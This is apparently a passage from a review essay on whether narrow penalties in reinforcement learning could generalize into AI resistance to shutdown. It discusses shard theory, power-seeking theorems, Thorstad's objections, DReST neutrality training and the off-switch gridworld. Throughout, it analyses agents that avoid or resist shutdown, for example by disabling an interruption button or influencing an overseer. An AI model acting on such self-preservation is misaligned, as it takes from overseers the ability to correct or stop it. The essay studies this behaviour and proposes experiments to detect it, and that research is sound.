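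Adventure Seeker produced a similar outcome, in which the reward drew the agent towards the edge and overcame its avoidance of it. But a DQN doesn't plan or reason about its own values, so updates to shared weights are enough to explain the result. None of these experiments tests whether an agent would deliberately work around a prohibition, or leave one out when it reflects on what it wants to become.

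Turner concludes that developers should train an AI to protect and help people, because such a value can reinforce itself. Cart-Pole shows that besides being rewarded for the good outcome, the agent has to keep meeting situations in which its choices determine whether the outcome is good. An AI that learned to look for people in danger might keep doing so, but if it learned to leave healthy people as they are, it would have as little data as an AI trained on a prohibition.

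A more general objection is that only differences between rewards matter. In a task without an end, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. Turner replied that this holds for optimal policies, but the policy an agent learns depends on the order in which rewards and penalties shaped it. The objection also fails when an episode can end early, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends.

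### When death gives no signal

In some environments, an agent can learn almost nothing from dying. If it has never received a reward, all its value estimates may be near 0, and a death with a reward of 0 then produces a TD error near 0. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Sidewalk, a simulated environment where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and death ends the episode without a penalty.

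Researchers recorded 38 short sequences of movement towards an area fatal to the agent and 38 of movement in other directions, then trained a memory network to tell them apart. The network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and issues a penalty if the match exceeds a threshold. The agent can therefore learn an aversion from examples without dying first, and the examples remain available while it keeps away.

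The researchers trained PPO agents for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps. For comparison, they included an older method that reacts to single images and always gives at least a small penalty.

| Agent | Average episode length | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images, always active | 61 | 0.028 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.057 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.026 |
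| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.082 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agents survived somewhat longer than agents trained with PPO alone, but the gains are only one to two times the reported variation. The average task reward never exceeded 0.001, although the paper's abstract describes an agent that can solve such environments. Earlier methods that started from a known optimal policy averaged 0.769. Longer episodes are also weak evidence of skilful avoidance, because an agent that hardly moves can reach the time limit.

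The always-active fear made episodes about half as long as with PPO alone, the opposite of the intended effect. It penalised the agent by about 0.49 points per step on average, and the agent could stop the penalties only by ending the episode. When an aversion to danger spreads to every state, it no longer favours safe states over dangerous ones and instead penalises the agent for staying alive, so the agent does best by dying early.

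### The price of a reflex to withdraw

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) measured what an agent loses through avoidance that it can't unlearn. Each agent combines two systems. One learns the value of each action from both rewards and punishments. The other learns only how much punishment to expect in each state and pushes the agent to withdraw, like an animal's defensive reflex. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how strongly this reflex influences the agent's choice of action.

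In a maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, the path to the larger reward passed through painful states with a total penalty of at least 0.5. Without the reflex, the agent reached the two rewards about equally often. As ω increased, it visited the right-hand side less, and the value of the larger reward spread back through fewer of the states leading to it. Mahajan calls this sampling asymmetry. Because the reflex kept the agent away from pain, the agent had less of the experience from which it could have learned that the larger reward was worth the pain.

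Stronger aversion (a higher ω) reduced harm only up to a point in two grid experiments. In a grid with a single goal and scattered painful states, an agent with ω = 0.5 suffered less pain than one with ω = 0.1. With ω = 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal, wandered for longer and did badly on both pain and speed. In a grid with three routes, the benefit reversed beyond ω = 0.7.

Mahajan's solution is to set ω from a running average of the size of recent TD errors, so that the reflex is strong when outcomes are uncertain and weakens as the agent learns. In the single-goal grid, this agent was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went astray at random. However, errors also shrink when an agent stops visiting places that would surprise it, so a low average can result from avoidance as well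 as from learning.

He looked for the same flexibility in 28 people, who touched or withdrew from virtual jellyfish to avoid painful shocks. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, their choices mattered only in the second half of the experiment. Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model with a flexible reflex fit the data better than one with a fixed reflex, which is suggestive but indirect evidence.

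### Avoidance learning in people

People also carry an aversion from one object to similar ones. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) measured how far this aversion spreads. They showed volunteers flower-like shapes that differed only in spikiness. If a dangerous shape appeared and the volunteer did nothing, a painful shock followed 80% of the time. Safe shapes never led to a shock. Pressing an escape button always prevented the shock, but every five presses added one extra shock at the end of the block, so the best strategy was to press only for dangerous shapes.

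A few trials used new shapes that were similar to the dangerous ones but never led to a shock. For the 26 people tested in a brain scanner, the researchers adjusted these shapes so that each person could tell them from the dangerous ones 75% of the time. Another 482 people did a similar task online, where they lost 10 cents instead of receiving a shock.

The volunteers escaped from the new shapes on 22% of trials in the scanner and 63% online. A person who mistakes a new shape for a dangerous one will also press the button to escape, so these rates aren't enough to show that value had spread. In the scanner group, such mistakes alone could have produced roughly the observed rate. The online rate is harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't adjust the shapes to each person's eyesight.

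To separate the two causes, they compared three learning models. The first allowed only for confusion between shapes. The second also let each outcome change the value of similar shapes, with an effect that shrank along a bell curve as the shapes became less similar. The third gave the curve separate widths for bad and neutral outcomes, and it fitted both groups best. Its average width for bad outcomes was about 27 times that for neutral outcomes in the scanner group and about 12 times online, which means that people learned to avoid a range of shapes after a bad outcome but learned about little more than the shape they had just seen after a neutral one.

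Volunteers who pressed the button also couldn't learn whether the shape would have been harmless, which was evidence that could have corrected these aversions. Escape from the new shapes remained fairly stable in the later blocks, and Norbury and colleagues suggest that this was partly because volunteers lacked that evidence.

Online volunteers whose aversions spread more widely reported more anxiety. An increase of one standard deviation in a combined measure of anxiety and intrusive thoughts was associated with an 11% wider generalization curve for bad outcomes. The width for neutral outcomes had no clear relation to any questionnaire. Wide generalization may contribute to anxiety, anxiety may widen generalization, or something else may cause both.

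### What does not carry over to networks

An ordinary value network has no built-in counterpart to the wider spread of bad outcomes seen in people. Reversing the sign of the TD error reverses the change at other states but does not change the kernel, so a reward and a penalty of equal size spread equally far if the starting weights are the same. A network can develop an asymmetry through the data it collects or through its design, as in Fujita and colleagues' use of separate weights for good and bad surprises. The human results are not a reason to assume that a standard DQN has one.

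The distinction between confusing two stimuli and spreading value between them also means something different for a network. A person may recognize a shape on one trial and mistake it for another on the next. A network without sensor noise always gives the same output for the same image, and any difference between two images can in principle affect its output. Whether similar images share value then depends on the kernel.

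The volunteers' persistent avoidance also does not show that a network's aversions would last. The volunteers completed 190 trials in one session, and dangerous shapes appeared throughout. A DQN can train for millions of steps without encountering the hazard again, and forgetting becomes a problem during such gaps.

The link with anxiety rests on people's reports about their own lives, and there is no comparable evidence for networks. Sanchez and colleagues compare their low-threshold agent to a person with an anxiety disorder, but they measured only episode length and reward. Even for animal research, LeDoux (2014) recommends replacing the term "fear conditioning" with language about threat detection and defence responses, because the older term suggests that conscious fear causes the behaviour.

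## The argument from narrow penalties to general avoidance of damage or shutdown

An ordinary value network has no built-in tendency to spread penalties further than rewards, so a general aversion to damage would have to come from training. It could arise through consolidation, the proposed process by which many narrow aversions come to act as one general avoidance. Suppose engineers train a household robot and penalize it whenever it hits a wall, falls down the stairs or overheats a motor. They never penalize it for shutting down. The argument that the robot could still come to resist shutdown has six steps:

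1. Training penalizes several specific harms.
2. The network represents something that these harms share.
3. Low value attaches to that shared feature.
4. Shutdown also has the feature.
5. The agent acts early to prevent shutdown.
6. The aversion outweighs task reward and instructions.

The experiments with lava, falling robots and dropped cubes are relevant to the early steps of the argument, but the agents in them had no way to prevent their own shutdown.

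### Values built from many events

The published work closest to this argument is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. They propose that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through reinforcement events and activate in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to artificial agents. The programme tries to explain how the pattern of reinforcement in training shapes the values an agent learns.

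Shard theory supports the claim that many separate events can build a lasting influence on behaviour. It gives less support to the claim that these influences merge, because shards depend on context. The robot might develop separate aversions to walls when it moves, to edges when it is near stairs, and to heat when it lifts something. None of these aversions need be active when a person reaches for the switch.

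The essay *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. It finds the theory similar to conditioning, but argues that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local. A person who already has the concept of injury might learn about injury in general from one burnt hand. That would make consolidation easier in people, and perhaps in networks that have learned broad concepts before anyone penalizes them. Turner's view that successful prohibitions stay simple is a reason to expect less consolidation.

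### How low value moves to a shared feature

A linear value function shows when consolidation would occur. Suppose the agent trains on n harms, each with a target of −1. Each harm has one feature of its own, equal to 1, and all of them share a damage feature with strength x. The agent also trains on m harmless states with a target of 0, which have the damage feature and one feature of their own. If all weights start at zero, a new state that shares only the damage feature with the training states ends up with the value

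V = −nx² / (1 + (n + m)x²)

| Penalized harms | Harmless states with the damage feature | New state's value, x = 1 | New state's value, x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.21 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 9 | 9 | −0.47 | −0.31 |

Penalizing more kinds of harm makes the new state's value lower, because every penalty changes the weight of the damage feature, while each of the other weights changes under only one kind of penalty. The argument is therefore right that an agent with varied narrow penalties can acquire a broader aversion than an agent with one.

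The calculation also assumes that the network has a damage feature, and the result depends heavily on how strong that feature is. A wall, a staircase and a hot motor look nothing alike, so a network can fit the three penalties with three separate features, and TD learning often leads critics to represent states more distinctly. Actors may share more, because the same response, such as stopping, can be right in all three cases. Large pretrained systems are more likely to have a damage feature. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites evidence that leading AI systems learn to represent concepts such as theft and apply what they have learned to new cases. He uses this to argue that such systems can behave well in unfamiliar situations, but the same ability could let them group very different harms together.

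Harmless examples limit how far the aversion spreads. A working robot routinely touches objects, warms its motors and drains its battery without a penalty. If these states activate the damage feature, training on them raises the feature's weight again, and the remaining penalty shifts to the features that distinguish a real collision from ordinary contact.

### Social feedback that outlasts the teacher

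A DQN can forget a correct aversion once the penalized event stops occurring. An agent could also lose a consolidated aversion this way after training, when nobody is left to issue penalties. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes an explanation of how people keep the values they learned from a caregiver and tests it with PPO agents.

Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with obstacles and a green square, all placed at random. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and an ordinary agent's performance rapidly fell to zero. Moving forward now brought only penalties, while turning on the spot brought none, so the agent had no reason to keep going to the square.

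The other agents had a second network, the internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. After the caregiver left, its predictions took the place of the real rewards:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal model's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After their caregiver left, agents with the internal model continued to reach the square as reliably as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

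The internal model also helped in new environments. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then let them learn from the internal model alone in grids with five. These agents did significantly better than agents whose weights stayed frozen after the first stage, and not significantly worse than agents that received the caregiver's real rewards. This is probably because the internal model only has to predict the reward for one action, whereas a policy has to get a whole sequence of actions right. In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. With the internal model, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

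When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agents earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. Some moved in loops that the model mistakenly rewarded.

Value internalization could also make a general aversion persist, although the caregiver in these experiments gave only positive rewards. Suppose an internal reward model learns from penalties for collisions and falls, and then predicts a penalty of −0.75 for obeying a shutdown request. Experience can correct a false aversion to a red door, but it would not correct this error, because the penalty comes from the agent's own reward model. The update target is −0.75, so obeying confirms the low value, and the error lasts until someone retrains the reward model. For the penalty to spread to shutdown, the model would need a feature that connects collisions and falls with shutdown.

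### What shutdown has in common with damage

The terminal state's value is fixed at 0, so an aversion to shutdown has to attach to something that comes before it, such as a hand near the switch, a message announcing the shutdown, or the action of obeying.

Whether an orderly shutdown shares a feature with damage depends on which feature the network has learned. Falls, collisions and overheated motors can all stop a robot from working, so the network might represent them as a coming loss of the ability to act. An orderly shutdown has that feature too. The three harms also push some part of the robot outside its normal range, which an orderly shutdown does not. If every penalized harm has both features at full strength, the training data don't determine which one the network relies on. In the linear example with three harms and no harmless states, each of the two weights would settle at −0.43,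 and shutdown would get a value of −0.43 instead of −0.75. A different network might put nearly all the weight on either feature, as with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun.

Ordinary shutdowns during training would correct the aversion. If the engineers switch the robot off every evening without a penalty, and the software stores the last step as the end of an episode, the target for that step is 0. Each shutdown then has the same effect as a walk through the harmless red door. The aversion is more likely to last if the robot rarely shuts down in training, or if the software treats a shutdown as an outside interruption and leaves the step out of the training data.

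### From low value to resistance

Suppose the aversion has formed and obeying a shutdown order has a value of −0.75. This alone gives the agent no reason to act before the order comes if it can walk away at that point. Q-learning takes the maximum over actions, which keeps a false penalty from spreading back more than one step when a better action is available.

Acting early is worthwhile only if waiting leads to a state where every action ends in shutdown, for example because a person can cut the power. The low value of that state then spreads back to earlier states. Ten steps before the power cut, waiting is worth −0.68 with a discount factor of 0.99 and −0.26 with 0.9. The agent must also expect some earlier action, such as blocking the door, to prevent the power cut. An agent that plans can work this out from its model of the environment, but an agent without a model can learn it only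 by trying to block doors or from similar experience. In an actor-critic agent with learning switched off, the low value that the critic assigns to the approaching shutdown does not affect what the actor does. Early prevention is therefore much less likely in a simple game-playing agent than in a system that plans ahead.

Turner expects an AI's other goals to work against a prohibition. With shutdown, the agent's task usually gives it another reason to avoid shutting down, since a robot that has shut down earns nothing more from its task. The aversion then has to outweigh only any loss from preventing the shutdown and whatever reward the agent expects for obeying. If the designers gave +1 for obedience during training, the value of obeying familiar orders will be close to +1, whatever the damage feature contributes. The outcome is less certain for an order unlike those in training. High value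 from the rewarded orders and low value from the penalized harms both spread to it, and which effect is larger depends on which of them the new situation resembles more.

### Penalties that make shutdown attractive

A reward of r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of +0.1 per step is worth 10, a penalty of −0.1 per step is worth −10, and a shutdown without reward is worth 0. Shutting down is therefore worse than continuing for the rewarded agent but better for the penalized one. Even if an aversion to shutdown lowered its value to −0.75, the penalized agent would still prefer it to continuing at −10.

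Narrow penalties meant to produce an aversion to shutdown also lower the value of continuing to operate. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step for working, but also receives an unavoidable penalty of −1 with probability p at each step. Continuing is worth (0.1 − p)/0.01, which is 5 if p is 0.05 and −10 if p is 0.2. If p is 0.1, the robot neither gains nor loses by stopping. A general aversion to damage can strengthen this effect in a dangerous workplace, where nearly every state has the damage feature, because the value of staying at work falls along with the value of an accident. Sanchez and colleagues' always-active fear penalty shortened episodes for a similar reason.

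In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could run, and a related agent that knows its environment from the start. The probabilities these agents use for what they might perceive next can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and perceives nothing more, so a sum of 0.7 means a 0.3 probability of death. They prove that such an agent values death the same as a permanent state with a reward of 0.

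Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to make a self-preserving agent seek its own death. This happens because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while all the others move. If the designers represented death as an explicit state and shifted its reward too, the agent's behaviour would stay the same.

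Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They present the idea tentatively and note that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous too.

They also show that an agent which has to learn about its environment is misled by its own survival. Suppose it considers two otherwise identical environments equally likely, one safe and one with a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous one a probability of only 11%. Its death would be the only proof of danger, but it can't learn after dying. Training in episodes removes this limitation because a DQN keeps learning after the robot falls or shuts down, as long as the last step is in its memory. A permanent shutdown after deployment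 would leave no such record to learn from.

### Avoiding shutdown without any penalty

An agent can also avoid shutdown because shutdown ends future reward. In the example with γ = 0.99, the agent that earns +0.1 a step would lose a discounted return of 10 if it were shut down, even if nobody has ever penalized it. CoinRun agents learned to avoid obstacles in the same way. This alternative explanation doesn't require any of the first four steps of the consolidation argument.

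In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how likely a trained agent is to have a reason to avoid shutdown in a situation it has never met. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for every state. Many goals, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun, would produce the same behaviour in training. They call the set of all goals consistent with that behaviour the training-compatible goal set, and they assume that the agent's goal is a random draw from it.

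The agent then finds itself in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to further unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, which means the agent has a way of returning to them with certainty, again and again. The shutdown state can bring its reward only once. A recurrent state can bring its reward many times, with later visits counting for less. Its discounted number of visits is

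V = E[Σγᵗ⁻¹ · I(sₜ = s_rec)]

where the sum runs over all future steps t and I is 1 when the agent is in the recurrent state and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent reaches this state after 50 steps and then returns every 10. V is about 6.4 if γ is 0.99, but only 0.009 if γ is 0.9.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Take a goal for which shutdown is the best choice, and exchange the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state with V above 1. The larger reward now lies where the agent can collect it repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer best. Since training never visited either state, the new goal still fits the training data. If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that don't. An earlier theorem by Turner and Tadepalli then implies that, among goals that favour one choice or the other, the share that favours avoiding shutdown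 is at least

n / (n + 1)

This is 75% for three recurrent states and 99% for 99 recurrent states. As γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the agent can reach counts.

For example, the new state might lead either to shutdown or to one of three states in which the agent can stay forever, with a reward of 1 for one of these four outcomes and 0 for the others. The agent shuts down only if the 1 is on shutdown, so it avoids shutdown under three of the four possible goals, which is n/(n + 1) for n = 3. The share can also be larger. If the four rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 in any order and γ is 0.99, staying in the best of the three states is worth at least 30 and shutdown is worth at most 1, so the agent avoids shutdown under all 24 arrangements.

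Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind the theorem and call for work that relaxes them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The condition on negative rewards is especially important for an agent with learned aversions. If the rewards in the small example are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −1, staying in any available state gives a total reward of −10 or lower, while shutdown gives −1 or higher, so the agent shuts down under all 24 arrangements. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent trained mainly through penalties would avoid shutdown.

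The last condition excludes many practical cases. A robot that ignores a shutdown order and resumes its usual work returns to states it visited in training. Swapping the rewards of those states could change the behaviour that training produced, so the proof doesn't apply. The robot might still avoid shutdown to keep earning its usual reward, but counting possible goals would not explain why.

### Thorstad's objections

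Thorstad's paper examines whether arguments like these show that it is hard to design competent agents that would shut down on request when their actions threatened an existential catastrophe. An agent could resist ordinary shutdown but not resist in such a case, so his conclusions don't rule out a learned aversion to shutdown. His objections do apply directly to the argument from future reward.

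The argument from instrumental convergence is the informal version of that route. Self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue it. Thorstad replies that an agent can have many goals at once. Staying active may help a robot clean more rooms but conflict with its goal of respecting what people want. Predicting what the robot will do requires knowing all its goals and how much each counts. He also considers the experimental evidence of shutdown resistance too limited to settle the matter.

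He then turns to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) about agents that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, press it themselves or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about manipulating the button as such. Like the results on reward sign, the theorem implies that some agents will resist shutdown and others will seek it.

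Thorstad objects that the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can also give the agent new information. Suppose continuing is worth +10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe. If the agent thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises its estimate to 2%, continuing is worth about −10, and the agent prefers to shut down. The request can also matter in itself to an agent that cares about respecting human preferences, because such an agent would no longer be indifferent to interfering with the button.

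This reply works only if the agent gives catastrophe a very low value or cares about human wishes, and Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the theorem could try to show that future agents will do neither. But the reply also provides another case in which aversion favours shutdown, since an agent that has learned to avoid harming others may shut down to avoid doing so.

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's use of a random draw. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it. Having four options doesn't make the chance of walking away only one in four, because the person has learned that stealing is wrong and applies that lesson to the snake as to other animals. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems generalize in the same way, so an agent that has learned to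 honour shutdown requests may also honour one in an unfamiliar setting. He agrees that training may include too few such requests, but points out that the theorem doesn't show this.

A further objection is that training agents to be neutral about how long they run may sacrifice more reward than necessary. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents this way in grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the episode. The agent scores highest for neutrality when it chooses each available length equally often, and it should collect as many coins as possible within whichever length it gets. If the short episode offers one coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes the 100. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, and Cullen and colleagues recognize the problem. Neutrality training removes the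 incentive to protect future reward. But if resistance to shutdown came mainly from a false aversion, ordinary shutdowns without a penalty during training might remove it with a much smaller loss of reward.

### Unvisited states are not interchangeable

The swap in Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires unvisited states to be interchangeable, with every arrangement of rewards across them equally likely. A network that generalizes doesn't meet this condition, because the value it assigns to an unvisited state depends on the visited states that resemble it. Thorstad uses this point to argue for compliance, but learned similarity can make compliance either more or less likely.

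In the small example with four outcomes and a single reward of 1, placing the reward uniformly at random puts it on shutdown 25% of the time. Suppose the agent often earned rewards for stopping when asked, and this makes shutdown nine times as likely to carry the reward as each of the other outcomes. The agent would then shut down 75% of the time. If shutdown instead resembles the falls and collisions that brought penalties, and this makes it a tenth as likely to carry the reward as each of the others, the agent would shut down about 3% of the time.

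A consolidated aversion is one possible cause of such a shift towards resistance. The two routes can therefore reinforce each other. Future reward gives the agent a reason to continue, and a learned aversion makes shutdown look worse than the mere absence of reward. The theorem does not determine the direction or size of the shift, which depends on what the agent encountered in training and how its network represents it.

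### Telling the two routes apart

When the agent has a lot to gain by continuing, both routes predict that it will avoid shutdown, so observing resistance during a rewarding task can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when continuing has zero or slightly negative value. The table compares an agent for which shutdown only ends reward with one that also has a learned aversion of −0.75.

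| Value of continuing | Shutdown valued at 0 | Shutdown valued at −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | Avoids shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
| 0 | Indifferent | Avoids shutdown |
| −0.5 | Accepts shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
| −10 | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown |

Researchers would learn the most from observing an agent that accepts a small penalty to prevent shutdown when it has no further reward to gain. They would also have to rule out that the agent overestimates the value of continuing, which they could do by offering a second way to end the episode, such as an unmarked exit with no reward and no resemblance to damage. An agent that overestimates the value of continuing would refuse both, so one that takes the exit but resists shutdown is averse to something specific about shutdown.

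To trace that aversion to narrow penalties, researchers would need to compare agents that differ only in how many kinds of harm they were penalized for. During the test, learning would need to be switched off and the agents would need to have the same future reward at stake. If consolidation is responsible, resistance to shutdown should increase with the variety of penalized harms and with how closely the signs of shutdown resemble damage. It should decrease after training on harmless states that share those signs. If the agent is only protecting future reward, resistance should disappear once the task is finished, whatever its past penalties.

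## Tests of whether shutdown behaviour generalizes

Narrow penalties could lead to resistance to shutdown only if training on one kind of event changes how an agent responds to a very different one. The closest experiments test an easier kind of generalization, which is whether a response trained on shutdown itself carries over to environments the agent has never seen.

### Rewarding neutrality about the length of a run

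In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in grids where pressing a button delays shutdown. In their simplest example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4. If the reward equals the coin's value, the agent learns to press the button every time.

Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), pays less for a run length the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent plays the same grid 32 times, with no memory of its earlier choices. On attempt i, a coin of value c brings the reward

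r = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent can collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable at the start. With λ = 0.9, the rewards in the example are as follows.

| Attempt | Earlier choices | Short run, coin worth 2 | Long run, coin worth 4 |
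|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Long, long | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Long, short | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that always takes the long run earns about 15.9 over the 32 attempts, while one that chooses at random with equal probability earns about 32.7 on average. An agent that strictly alternated would earn slightly more, but it would have to remember its last choice.

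The researchers scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the choice between run lengths, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0 if the agent always chooses the same length, and about 0.74 for a split of 79 to 21. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

The agents were trained with either PPO or A2C, another actor-critic method, for 100 million steps on 976 grids. They were then tested on 200 grids whose layouts did not appear in training, even in rotated or mirrored form.

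| Agent | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality, training grids | Neutrality, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

Most of the neutrality carried over to the new grids. DReST agents were also more useful there than agents with the ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and by a reported 18% with A2C (the averages in the table give 17%). Cullen and colleagues suggest that the random choices kept the agents from overfitting, which would fit the CoinRun result that random actions improved performance on new levels. A higher usefulness score doesn't necessarily mean more coins, since a short run in the example gets the maximum score for collecting 2 coins.

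Neutrality generalized better when the training grids were more varied. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on 34 layouts had a neutrality of 0.52 on new grids. This rose to 0.70 when rotations and reflections were added, and to 0.81 when the smallest grids were also shifted around. Neutrality on the training grids stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 in all three cases, so, as in CoinRun, good results in training were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

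The experiment shows that a response to shutdown can spread to unseen states through shared weights, as other learned behaviour does. It doesn't show that value spreads to shutdown from anything else, because the grids contained no hazards or penalties and the reward acted directly on the choice the researchers later tested. The transfer was also fairly easy, because the input had separate layers for the button and the time left, so the network didn't have to identify either from an image.

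### From coins to a human overseer

Cullen and colleagues also described the task in words and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to choose among five courses of action. The 400 training prompts used coin values up to 25, and the 1,000 test prompts used values from 30 to 55. With the ordinary reward, the model pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 tests. With DReST, it took the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. It never made a wasteful choice, and its neutrality was 0.97.

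The test prompts differed from the training prompts only in their numbers and the order of the options. A further test used 100 prompts that differed more, because they let the model influence when a human overseer would shut it down. In one prompt, leaving the overseer alone gave a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gave a 25% chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75% chance of a late one with 30. Influencing the overseer therefore raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, but yields fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late. A model that is neutral in the intended sense treats the chance of an early shutdown as fixed, so it should leave the overseer alone.

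The model trained with the ordinary reward chose influence in 91% of the tests, and the DReST model did so in 47%. This is a large reduction, but choosing between the two options at random would give 50%. DReST had trained the model to divide its choices about evenly between two good options. The 47% could come from the model doing the same here or from a weak tendency to leave the overseer alone, and this test can't show which.

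*Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained on ordinary forks, which may recognize a new fork of similar design but fail on a wooden one with two tines. Larger coin values, like the similar fork, are close to the training data. The overseer is further from it, and shutdown is further still from an agent's experience of lava.

Cullen and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether neutral agents avoid spending resources to change the time of shutdown when outcomes are uncertain, and they plan to try larger environments. Neutrality is meant to keep an agent open to shutdown even if it has learned the wrong goals, but they acknowledge that training agents to be robustly neutral might be as hard as training them to have the right goals.

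### The off-switch gridworld

An older experiment shows how the details of an algorithm can determine whether an agent learns to avoid interruption. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small environments for safety problems, including one with an off-switch. The agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth +50 and loses 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button.

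An A2C agent learned to use the button, but Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, did not. Rainbow learns the value of each action separately from what the agent does next. When the interruption held the agent in place, Leike and colleagues stored the action that the environment had forced on it instead of the one it had chosen. The chosen action therefore kept the value it had earned in uninterrupted episodes. They stress that the result depends on storing the forced action, which required a small change to their program.

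The A2C agent learned its avoidance from the interruption itself rather than from some other penalty. It had encountered the interruption many times in training, and each time it lost reward through extra steps and the missed goal. Leike and colleagues trained and tested the agent in the same grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have looked for such a button in a different one. Results from another environment in the set give reason to doubt that it would. Agents that had learned to cross a lava lake in one layout behaved erratically when the bridge moved by one cell, and sometimes ran straight into the lava.

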